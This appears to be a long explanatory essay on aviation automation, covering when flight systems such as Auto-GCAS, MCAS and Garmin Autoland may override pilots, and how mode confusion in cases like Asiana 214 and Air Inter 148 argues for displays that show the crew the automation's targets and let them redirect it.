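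This rule lets a machine overrule a trained human who may know more about the surrounding traffic. It is still a good rule, because both crews can follow it without talking to each other, and they have no time to agree on another plan. The pilots keep their hands on the controls throughout. Since 2009 Airbus has also offered an autopilot that flies the advisory itself, and a pilot can disconnect it.

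### Fighters that pull up by themselves

An airliner's ground proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact, which usually leaves the crew time to climb away. A fighter pilot at low level may have two or three seconds. The pilot may also be unconscious, because a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Flying into the ground caused roughly three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths in the US Air Force.

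The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) takes control in such cases. In the version Inagaki describes, the system first issues a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more, but if the pilot does not respond, the computer flies the recovery.

The Air Force began using Auto-GCAS on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. By the early 2020s it credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. One was a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. His aircraft dived at supersonic speed while his instructor radioed him to recover. The system began to pull the aircraft out of the dive, and he regained consciousness during the recovery.

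That save is hard to dispute, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. If a pilot was merely distracted, nobody can know whether he would have reacted in time. A count of saves also omits the occasions when the system interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. The developers took that risk seriously enough to rank avoiding collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

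### How a run-time monitor decides

Auto-GCAS is an example of a run-time monitor. It repeats the same short calculation many times a second.

1. Predict the path. The monitor takes the aircraft's position, speed and direction, and projects them over a stored map of the terrain.
2. Compute the recovery. It works out how much height the aircraft would lose if it rolled its wings level and pulled up now.
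3. Wait, then act. As long as that recovery would clear the ground by a set buffer, the monitor leaves the pilot alone. It takes control when any further delay would use up the buffer.
4. Hand back. Once the aircraft is climbing clear of the terrain, the monitor returns control to the pilot.

The monitor does not need to determine why the aircraft is diving, because the same calculation works whether the pilot is unconscious or disoriented or the autopilot is faulty. Engineers therefore also propose such monitors for learned controllers, whose behaviour is harder to predict than the height needed to pull out of a dive.

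Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres a second. The controls take one second to respond, and the aircraft then pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g, or about 39.2 metres per second squared. "Net" means after gravity has taken its share, so the pilot feels nearly 5 g. If the speed stays constant, the pull-up follows part of a circle:

height lost during the delay = 200 × sin 30° × 1 = 100 m

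radius of the circle = 200² ÷ 39.2 ≈ 1,020 m

height lost in the pull-up = 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m

The total is 237 metres, so without a buffer the monitor must act at about 240 metres above the ground. A 50-metre buffer for errors in the map and the height measurement would raise this to about 290 metres.

A pilot who needs five seconds to notice the danger and start pulling up would lose 500 metres in that time, and would need a warning at about 640 metres. Fighter pilots often dive below that height on purpose, so a warning that early would go off during many ordinary manoeuvres. A machine that reacts in one second can wait until the aircraft is lower, which is much of the argument for letting it act.

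The answer is reliable only if the assumptions are correct. If the aircraft is carrying heavy weapons and can manage only 3 g net, it will lose about 182 metres in the pull-up instead of 137. The extra 45 metres would use up almost the whole buffer. A larger buffer would cover this, but the system would then interrupt more pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

### The 737 MAX

The larger engines of the Boeing 737 MAX tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. It trimmed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. At full travel, the stabiliser can overpower the elevators, the smaller hinged surfaces behind it that pilots move with the control column.

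The NTSB, the United States accident investigation board, describes the logic of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drawing on the preliminary accident reports. MCAS trimmed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. A high reading from one sensor was enough, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

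Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted it the day before. As the nose came up for takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up, and MCAS trimmed it down again.

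The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the captain restored the trim after each activation without telling the first officer what he was doing. After 21 activations, the captain handed the controls to the first officer, who did not trim back far enough. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

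A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the automatic trimming and moved two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. The captain switched the motor back on, but the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight and the crew turned the trim wheel by hand.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure for crews to turn off electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. The Ethiopian Airlines crew that left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 used the switches. By then, the left sensor's reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees and MCAS had trimmed the nose down twice. The captain had countered only part of this, and without electric trim the crew had no easy way to correct the rest. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser kept them from turning the trim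 wheel by hand. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

During development, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation "major", a category for failures that reduce control or increase workload. The rating assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the trim movement, counter it at once without unusual skill or strength, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. A more severe rating would have required stronger protection against a single faulty sensor.

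Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The test did not include the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a shaking column or disagreeing displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had expected crews to respond correctly within three seconds and had never simulated repeated activations.

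A pilot's usual instinct when the aircraft's nose drops is to pull back on the column. On earlier 737s this also stopped a runaway trim motor, because a switch under the cockpit floor cut the motor whenever the column moved against the trim. Barshi and colleagues explain that Boeing had to disable this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore stopped an ordinary trim runaway but not one caused by MCAS, and the Lion Air pilots had no information that MCAS existed.

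Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors and found that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the crash. The crew of the previous flight, for instance, did not report the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. But a system that can overpower the pilot should not depend on perfect maintenance and an ideal crew response. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly.

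In Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in 2020, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

### Qantas 72

Comparing sensors reduces the risk of a false override but does not eliminate it. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, some of them showing a very high angle of attack. The flight control computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down to about 8 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his stick, which at first seemed to have no effect. Within three minutes, the computers pushed the nose down again, less violently.

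At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many when they hit the ceiling. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

The A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors and a filter against false values. If one value jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another false value arrived just as that period ended, the computers could accept it as real. Only one pitch-down of this kind is known in about 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340.

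As on the MAX, false angle-of-attack data caused an unwanted command, but this one lasted less than two seconds and the aircraft was seven miles up. The pilots had control again before they could have diagnosed the fault. On the MAX, the false reading persisted, each activation added to any trim the crew had not removed, and the aircraft were close to the ground. A designer who cannot rule out false activations can still limit how long each one lasts, how far it moves the controls and whether it can repeat. A minimum height for activation may also help, although a system like Auto-GCAS cannot have one.

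### The King Air and Garmin Autoland

In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew for hours with nobody conscious at the controls before crashing in South Dakota. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the accident inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a system that can land an aircraft when its pilot is incapacitated.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways Autoland can activate. Somebody on board can press a button. The system can detect erratic flying, stabilise the aircraft and check whether the pilot responds. A separate function called Emergency Descent Mode can also bring the aircraft to a lower altitude after a loss of cabin pressure, and the system then checks again for a response. If nobody responds, Autoland chooses an airport, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

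Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin altitude passed its limit, and the system flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Its broadcasts wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation".

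According to the FAA's description, a pilot who responded after the descent would have kept Autoland from taking over. If the King Air's system worked that way, the pilots must have left the check unanswered, but the operator did not explain in its statement whether this was deliberate. The operator did say that they chose to leave the system on once it had engaged. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems and the pilots' emergency authority under section 91.3. The pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

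The all-or-nothing choice extended to the radio. The Air Current reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the King Air's crew saying they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Another voice said that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland. Meanwhile, the tower controller was treating the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. Garmin had thought mostly about frightened passengers, who should keep their hands off the flight controls, and less about what a conscious pilot would want to change.

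The FAA and Garmin had based their safety case on an incapacitated crew, so Autoland could meet a lower reliability standard than automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three copies of critical equipment. Some invented numbers illustrate why this assumption matters. Suppose Autoland fails on one landing in 1,000. If the only pilot is unconscious, almost everyone aboard would die without Autoland, so it saves about 999 flights in 1,000. If a fit crew would crash in only one in 10,000 emergencies, leaving the system on makes a crash ten times as likely. A crew flying in ice over mountains with an unexplained failure might reasonably judge their own risk to be much higher, and pilots who stay alert can also catch some of the system's failures.

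The King Air's crew would have had to catch some failures themselves, because Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around. According to the FAA, it also does not avoid other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or detect vehicles on the runway. At Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, the controller kept traffic out of its way. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, and The Air Current found little guidance in it for a pilot who wants to supervise the system.

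The FAA opened an investigation, and AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the NTSB was also looking into the event. Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026, so the public record is mainly statements from the operator and Garmin, both of which have reputations to protect. A Garmin spokeswoman said in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event.

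More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one real activation. One success is very weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that worked only half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of producing it. Garmin's flight tests are better evidence for ordinary landings, but they are less informative about how crews who are awake will behave when the system takes over.

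### When false activations outnumber real ones

A very accurate monitor can still be wrong most of the times it activates if the danger it guards against is rare. Suppose a fleet flies ten million hours a year and the danger arises once in a million hours, or ten times a year. A monitor that catches nearly every case but activates falsely once in 100,000 hours will produce 100 false activations a year. About 91 per cent of its roughly 110 activations will therefore be false.

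If the danger were ten times as common, half of the activations would be real. This helps explain why automatic recovery suits fighters, which often fly fast near the ground, better than airliners, which rarely do. It also explains why experience can mislead a crew, since pilots who have seen only false activations may resist a real one.

The number of false activations matters less than the harm they do. Suppose each real activation in the imagined fleet saves an aircraft. If one false activation in 100 causes a crash, the monitor saves ten aircraft a year and destroys one. If two in three do, it destroys about 67. Three known flights had the MAX fault, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but even a very low rate of sensor failure could not justify an override with a similar record.

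Requiring two sensors to read high before the monitor acts can greatly reduce false activations. If each sensor wrongly reads high once in 100,000 hours and the two fail independently, the chance of a false activation in any hour is one in ten billion. In practice the gain is smaller, because ice, a maintenance mistake or a software error can affect both sensors together.

The drawback is that the monitor switches off whenever the sensors disagree, which would happen about 200 times a year in the imagined fleet. If each outage lasted five hours, the fleet would fly 1,000 hours a year without the monitor and encounter the danger during those hours about once in 1,000 years. That risk is small unless the same event both disables the sensors and creates the danger. This happened on Air France 447, where the ice that removed the stall protection also set off the confusion in which the crew stalled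 the aircraft.

### Conditions for an override

The cases differ mainly in what the machine was meant to achieve, what it could sense, whether a person could have done the job in time, and how the crew could take back control.

| Override | Goal | Sensing | Could a person act in time? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | Miss the ground | Navigation data and a terrain map | Often not | The pilot can override it, and it hands back by itself |
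| TCAS advisory | Miss another aircraft | Transponder replies | Yes, if warned and told which way to go | The pilot flies the manoeuvre and can refuse |
| MCAS as first delivered | Lower the nose at a high angle of attack | One sensor at a time | Usually | Trim switches, or a cutout that also removes electric trim |
| A330 stall protection | Prevent a stall | Three sensors and an imperfect filter | Not always | None for the first moments, but the false command soon ended |
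| Autoland | Land at a suitable airport | Satellite position, maps and weather, but no traffic | Yes on the King Air, not if the pilot is unconscious | Cancel everything |

A machine that may override the crew needs a narrow goal, because it will pursue that goal even when something else matters more. "Do not hit the ground" almost never conflicts with what a pilot wants, but "land at a suitable airport" can conflict with the traffic, the state of the runway and the crew's own plan. MCAS also had a narrow goal, so a narrow goal is not enough by itself.

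The sensing must be reliable in the conditions that trigger the override, including when a sensor has just failed. Before letting a machine overrule the crew, an assessor should ask what it would do with each input stuck at its worst value. The original MCAS would have kept trimming the nose down for as long as the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand.

The third condition is that no human can act in time, because there are too few seconds or nobody is conscious. Inagaki applies this to engine failures during takeoff. The pilot should stop below a decision speed called V1 and continue from V1 onwards. In his mathematical model, the pilot should make that decision well below V1, but the computer should make it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Each second of hesitation can use up 75 metres of runway. The result depends on the assumed reliability of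 the pilot and the engine monitor, but it challenges the principle, which Billings defended, that the human should always have the final authority.

Inagaki's compromise is to let pilots consent beforehand to automatic action in emergencies. He also adds a level 6.5 to Sheridan's scale, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it. His example is an American Airlines Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew responded to the ground warning with full thrust and a hard pull-up, but they had left the speedbrakes out. He argues that the automation should have retracted them, because a pilot would almost never want speedbrakes and full thrust together. The A320 already retracts them automatically in that situation. This kind of override is easier to defend than most because it helps pilots do what they are already trying to do.

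False activations of the override must be rare and survivable. The designer should multiply their expected number by the harm each could do and compare the result with the lives the override would save.

The crew must also be able to override the automation under pressure, using actions that come naturally to pilots. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 selected a go-around by mistake and then tried to continue the landing by pushing the control column forward. The autopilot kept trimming the stabiliser to raise the nose, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Pushing that hard makes the pilot's intention clear, so it should disconnect the automation. With Auto-GCAS, however, an unconscious pilot slumped against the stick must not cancel the recovery.

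If a proposed override fails one of these conditions, the designer can often give the machine less authority instead of abandoning the override. If the sensing is poor, the machine can warn the crew and leave the action to them. If pilots may have good reasons to exceed a limit, the controls can resist but still let them exceed it. A system like Autoland may take over when the crew is in fact conscious, so the pilots should be able to take back the radio or choose another airport while the automation keeps flying.

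## Showing the crew what the automation is doing and letting them redirect it

Pilots must know what the automation is doing before they can correct one part of it. On most airliners, the flight mode annunciator shows this in a row of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main display. Pilots may miss a change in an abbreviation, or read it correctly without knowing what it implies.

Mode confusion can last for minutes without anyone noticing. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the crew sees the aircraft do something they did not expect. Some confusions never produce a surprise because the crew's mistake about the mode happens to do no harm.

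### How a mode changes without a command

Armed modes and protections take effect without a further command. A selection in one system can also change the mode of another. On the Boeing 777, for instance, choosing a new autopilot pitch mode may also change the autothrottle's mode.

In 1995, Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, described a simulator session in which an airline crew flew an MD-88. The captain had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, and the display showed that the level-off was armed. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to altitude capture, the mode that gradually levels the aircraft off. About a tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to adjust the climb. This took the autopilot out of capture and back to a climb with no altitude to stop at. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a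 minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

The altitude capture had armed, and the pilot's own adjustment had cancelled it. The annunciator displayed every step, but it showed altitude capture for only a tenth of a second. After that, the lasting clue was a blank space where the armed mode had been, and a moment earlier the same blank had meant that the capture was under way.

### What the simulator studies found

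Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran the best-known experiments on this problem. For the first, published in 1994, they had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 flight that included difficulties drawn from pilot surveys, incident reports and observations of training. The tasks tested what the pilots knew about the flight management system, whether they could apply that knowledge in flight and whether they kept track of the system's modes. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations. They had trouble mostly in unusual situations with little time, where they lost track of the active mode or did not fully understand how the system's functions fitted together.

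In a study published in 2000, Sarter and Woods then tested 18 experienced Airbus A320 pilots in a full-mission simulator. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft. Pilots also had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more on its own and its functions depended more on one another.

In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to record where twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour scenario. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic values much more than the mode annunciations. They often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice one that had changed automatically. Some looked at an annunciation without working out its consequences, a problem that designers could not have fixed by making the letters larger.

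All three experiments built traps into their flights, so they can't show how often pilots fall into such traps in service. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts estimated this from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, published in 2017. Pilots reported about three automation surprises a year each, and fewer than 10 per cent of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember, so the number of mode confusions is probably higher. Most seem to be harmless, so a crew can hold a wrong belief about a mode for years without finding out.

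### Asiana 214, mode by mode

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain training on the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The weather was clear, but the radio glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves.

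One autopilot mode, flight level change, was central to the accident. In this mode the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle sets thrust to climb or descend to the selected altitude. The sequence below follows the NTSB's account, which Albright's *Case Study* reproduces at length. The last column is a suggestion for what a display of the current target could have shown.

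| Pilot flying's action | What he wanted or expected | What the automation did | A display of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected a lower speed in flight level change, about 14 nautical miles out | To slow down and keep descending | Raised the nose to lose speed, so the descent became shallower | "Slowing to 180, descent reduced" |
| Selected vertical speed, 1,000 feet a minute | To get back to the right path | Held that rate, which was too low; the autothrottle began controlling speed | "Path needs a faster descent" |
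| Set 3,000 feet in case of a go-around | No effect for now | Kept descending | "3,000 stored, not in use" |
| Selected flight level change at about 1,550 feet | A faster descent | Raised the nose and added thrust to climb | "Climbing to 3,000" |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle to control speed again once he let go | Went into HOLD, in which it does not move the levers | "Thrust: pilot" |
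| Set 137 knots for landing | The autothrottle to keep 137 | Left the levers at idle | "137: no automatic thrust" |

According to an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot apparently forgot that he had selected 3,000 feet less than a minute before choosing flight level change. The altitude was displayed, but nothing connected it to the button he was about to press. He did not call out the selection, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. The words "Climbing to 3,000" would have given both of them a reason to object.

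The change to HOLD came 77 seconds before impact. For the first 42 seconds, the speed was falling towards 137 knots, as the crew wanted, so the idle thrust looked right, as it had at Schiphol. The speed reached 137 knots at 500 feet and kept falling. A warning chime sounded at 114 knots, about 11 seconds before impact, when a prompt go-around would probably still have cleared the seawall. The instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds later, which was too late.

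On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors and then turning one back on. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, having both off at once with the autopilot disconnected would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed. The instructor switched off only the pilot's side. Following the usual practice could therefore also have saved the aircraft, but the pilots had not been taught about this side effect and had no reason to think that the order of the switches mattered.

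### Whether a better display would have helped

Both pilots' displays showed HOLD, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. Neither pilot remembered seeing the change, nor did the first officer watching from behind. Anyone who blames the display therefore has to explain why a different message would have worked better.

Part of the answer is what the pilots took the word to mean. The pilot flying told investigators he believed the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on. He also thought it would add thrust at the minimum speed, as a protection on the Airbus he used to fly would. The 777 has a function that engages the autothrottle at low speed, but it does not work in HOLD. If it had worked in that mode, it would have added thrust at about 124 knots, roughly 20 seconds before impact.

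Other pilots shared his misunderstanding. One Asiana instructor predicted that the autothrottle would keep controlling speed after a pilot pulled the levers back in this situation, and another did not know what it would do. An FAA test pilot on the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, had not understood the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator said, "I don't think it was widely known at all," according to FlightGlobal.

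AINonline's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but also faulted the warning that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. Boeing answered that the autothrottle had worked as expected and that the crew had clear signs of trouble at 500 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014).

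The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* includes the crew's handling of the descent and speed, and their late go-around, in the probable cause, and lists the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director, and Boeing's inadequate description of them, among the contributing factors. That division seems fair. The airspeed indicator was correct throughout, and a crew that had watched it would have avoided the crash without knowing what HOLD meant. But a design whose behavior experienced instructors cannot predict will mislead other crews too.

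The message "137: no automatic thrust", shown beside the speed, would have been easier to notice and understand than HOLD, because pilots look at speed much more often than at modes and would not have needed to remember the mode logic. Nobody has shown that it would have been enough for a tired crew who were high, fast and short of time.

A better low-speed alert might have been a surer remedy. The aircraft's existing alert was meant to prevent stalls in cruise. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) suggests that an alert for approaches may need to account for height and engine response time as well as speed. An alert at the landing reference speed of 132 knots would have sounded about 27 seconds before impact. But it would also sound whenever a gust briefly slowed a normal approach, so the designer would have to find a threshold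 at which crews would not learn to ignore the alert.

### The wrong kind of number

A pilot can also enter a target that the automation follows correctly, but in units the pilot did not intend. On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but their leading explanation was that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and entered it while the autopilot was set to accept vertical speed.

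The same window and knob served both purposes. It showed the angle as "−3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "−33". At a ground speed of 150 knots, or about 15,200 feet a minute, the intended descent would have been:

15,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet a minute

The aircraft descended almost four times as fast. The window showed the target, so displaying a number is not enough if a different kind of target can look nearly the same. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of the vertical speed.

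### Observability and directability

Earl Wiener reported in 1989 that pilots asked what their automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. David Woods and other researchers use "observability" to mean how easily a crew can answer such questions. Observability depends on the person as well as the equipment, so a display full of accurate data has low observability if a busy pilot cannot turn the data into an answer in time.

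Directability is the crew's ability to get the automation to do what they want and to stop what it is doing now. It depends mainly on whether they can do this without returning to full manual control, which may add a great deal of work at the worst moment. The 737 MAX cutout switches provided low directability because they disabled the electric trim along with MCAS.

Automation can be easy to redirect without making clear to the crew what it is doing. A pilot could take the 777's autothrottle out of HOLD by selecting another autopilot pitch mode or another autothrottle mode, but a crew that believed the autothrottle was already controlling speed had no reason to do either. The Air Inter crew could likewise have changed the descent rate by turning one knob.

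An assessor can test observability by stopping a simulation without warning, hiding the displays, and asking the crew what the automation is controlling, what its targets are and what it will do next. To test directability, the assessor gives the crew a new goal and records how many actions and seconds they need to reach it, and how much automation they have to give up.

### Checking on paper what a pilot can know

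Simulator trials sample a few situations, but some defects can be found by reasoning before anyone builds a simulator. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, compare a model of the machine with a model of what its operator can know. An ideal reasoner would know everything that follows from the displays. A real pilot wouldn't, so they build up the pilot's knowledge in three limited steps:

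1. Explicit knowledge is what the displays show.
2. Automatic knowledge is what a trained person sees at once, such as which of two numbers is larger.
3. Deductions are the rules in the pilot's mental model. The pilot applies them once, to the results of the first two steps, and does not build further chains of reasoning on them.

In symbols, the pilot's knowledge in a situation *l* is:

Θ(*l*) = *d*(*a*(*f*(*l*)))

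Here *f* gives the explicit knowledge, *a* adds the automatic knowledge and *d* applies the deductions.

Their aviation example is an aircraft on final approach. The displays show that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up, and the pilot sees at once that the aircraft is not ready to land. The pilot knows from training that an aircraft on final approach must have full flaps and its gear down and locked, and so concludes that they must go around.

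The pilot's knowledge must be *sound*, meaning that everything the pilot concludes is true, and *adequate*, meaning that the pilot recognises every unacceptable state as unacceptable. Soundness requires accurate displays and correct rules.

Moses and Shamo imagine a designer who saves money by fitting a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, the pilot cannot tell whether the wheels are locked down, which is safe for landing, or still moving, which is not. A pilot who assumes the wheels are down will sometimes be wrong, and one who does not may fail to recognise a dangerous state.

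In a sound system, a pilot can know something only if it is true in every situation that looks the same from the pilot's seat. If one of those situations is safe and another is not, the pilot cannot know whether the current one is safe. Training cannot solve this problem, so the designer has to change what the displays show.

A designer can list the states the automation can be in and what the displays show in each, then look for a safe and an unsafe state with identical displays and change the displays wherever such a pair exists. For the remaining states, the designer can write down the rule a pilot would need to recognise the danger, and check that the manuals and training teach it.

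The method finds no identical pair in the Asiana 214 case, because HOLD and the speed-control mode had different labels. The fault was in the pilot's rule, "if the autothrottle is on, it will keep the speed", which is false in HOLD. Better training could have corrected this, and so could a simpler autothrottle that always kept the speed when it was on.

The method has a major limitation because Moses and Shamo assume that operators notice and understand what the displays show, and that they reach their conclusions immediately. The eye-tracking results contradict the first assumption. An interface that fails the check is defective, but a busy crew may still be unable to follow one that passes.

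Their full worked case, the Therac-25, is also much smaller than an airliner's automation. This radiation therapy machine gave six people massive overdoses in the 1980s. In two of those accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine did not register the change, and its screen did not show that it had missed it.

For larger systems, engineers can have a computer do the search. In 2002 John Rushby of SRI International described how to use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. He gave it one model of the MD-88's autopilot and another of a pilot's beliefs about the autopilot, and it searched for a sequence of events after which the two no longer matched. It found the missed level-off that Palmer had described. The result depends on someone writing a realistic model of the pilot's beliefs, and the Asiana interviews show that trained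 pilots on one fleet can have different beliefs.

### Designing the display and the controls

The first rule is to show the target, and which system or person is pursuing it, next to the value it affects. A pilot has to recall a rule from training to interpret a mode name, but can compare "climbing to 3,000" directly with the plan. More text can clutter the display, so the designer should also remove modes where possible. The NTSB called for a simpler autoflight design as well as better training. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) used Asiana 214 to ask whether some automation is too complex for busy operators to understand and use with confidence.

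Automation should announce a change before making it, while the crew can still stop it with one button. Airline crews already do this for each other when they confirm a new waypoint before activating it. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe a similar routine, "verbalize, verify, monitor", in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. Automation could handle the "verbalize" step by showing "will climb to 3,000" before moving the thrust levers.

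If the automation announced every change, the crew would soon stop listening. Announcements are most useful for changes that no pilot selected, that reverse a climb or descent, or that remove a protection. When seconds matter, as in an escape from terrain, the automation should act and explain at the same time.

Automation should also show the crew its limits and alert them when they need to step in. Some limits are easy to report because they are part of the design. When the 777's autothrottle is in HOLD, it will not engage automatically at low speed. The software can always detect this condition, so it could display it whenever the speed falls below the target. Automation can report other problems, such as a false height reading, only if it compares independent sources.

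When the automation needs help, its message has to include what the crew should do and how long they have. For example, "Set thrust by hand now" lets the crew act without the investigation that "Autothrottle fault" would prompt.

Pilots need ways to correct the automation without disconnecting it. They should be able to change a target, reject one planned action or take over one control while the automation handles the rest. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* is one of several engineering studies on achieving a "bumpless" transfer of control, meaning one without a sudden change in the aircraft's behaviour.

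Partial control can confuse pilots because each combination of manual and automatic control is another state to track. The autothrottle at Schiphol resumed control of the levers after the pilot moved them, while the one at San Francisco stopped controlling the levers and never resumed. Either behaviour can suit some situations, but a pilot who expects the wrong one may crash. Designers should choose one response to a pilot moving the levers, use it in every mode if possible, and show afterwards whether the pilot or the autothrottle controls the thrust.

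### Whether to call it a teammate

In her 2026 talk, Amy Pritchett proposed judging automation by its teamwork as well as its technical performance. As Aerospace America reports, she wants it to announce what it is doing and why, recognise when it is near its limits and ask for help, adapt to changing goals, and explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can quickly grasp. Her example of such an explanation is one pilot telling another that they will slow down if they meet turbulence. From one sentence, the listener learns in advance what the plan is, what would trigger it and the reason for it.

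She demands more than better annunciation. A 777 autothrottle that announced HOLD perfectly would still need information about the crew's goal to adapt when that goal changed from descending to maintaining speed.

Shively and colleagues go further and argue that designers should treat advanced automation as a teammate. Their model is crew resource management, the training that airlines introduced after accidents in which capable crews failed to work together. It teaches junior pilots to speak up, captains to listen, and everyone to take over tasks from an overloaded colleague. Designers can borrow from its decades of tested practices. Treating automation as a teammate also requires information to flow both ways between it and the crew, which doesn't happen in most present systems.

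The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the teammate metaphor in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He argues that it leads designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently, and that it blurs human responsibility. In a cockpit, a pilot who thinks of the autothrottle as a colleague may also wrongly expect it to recognize the danger and say so if it stops controlling the speed, as a first officer would. Sheridan calls automation "alien" and warns that users sometimes expect it to know more than it does.

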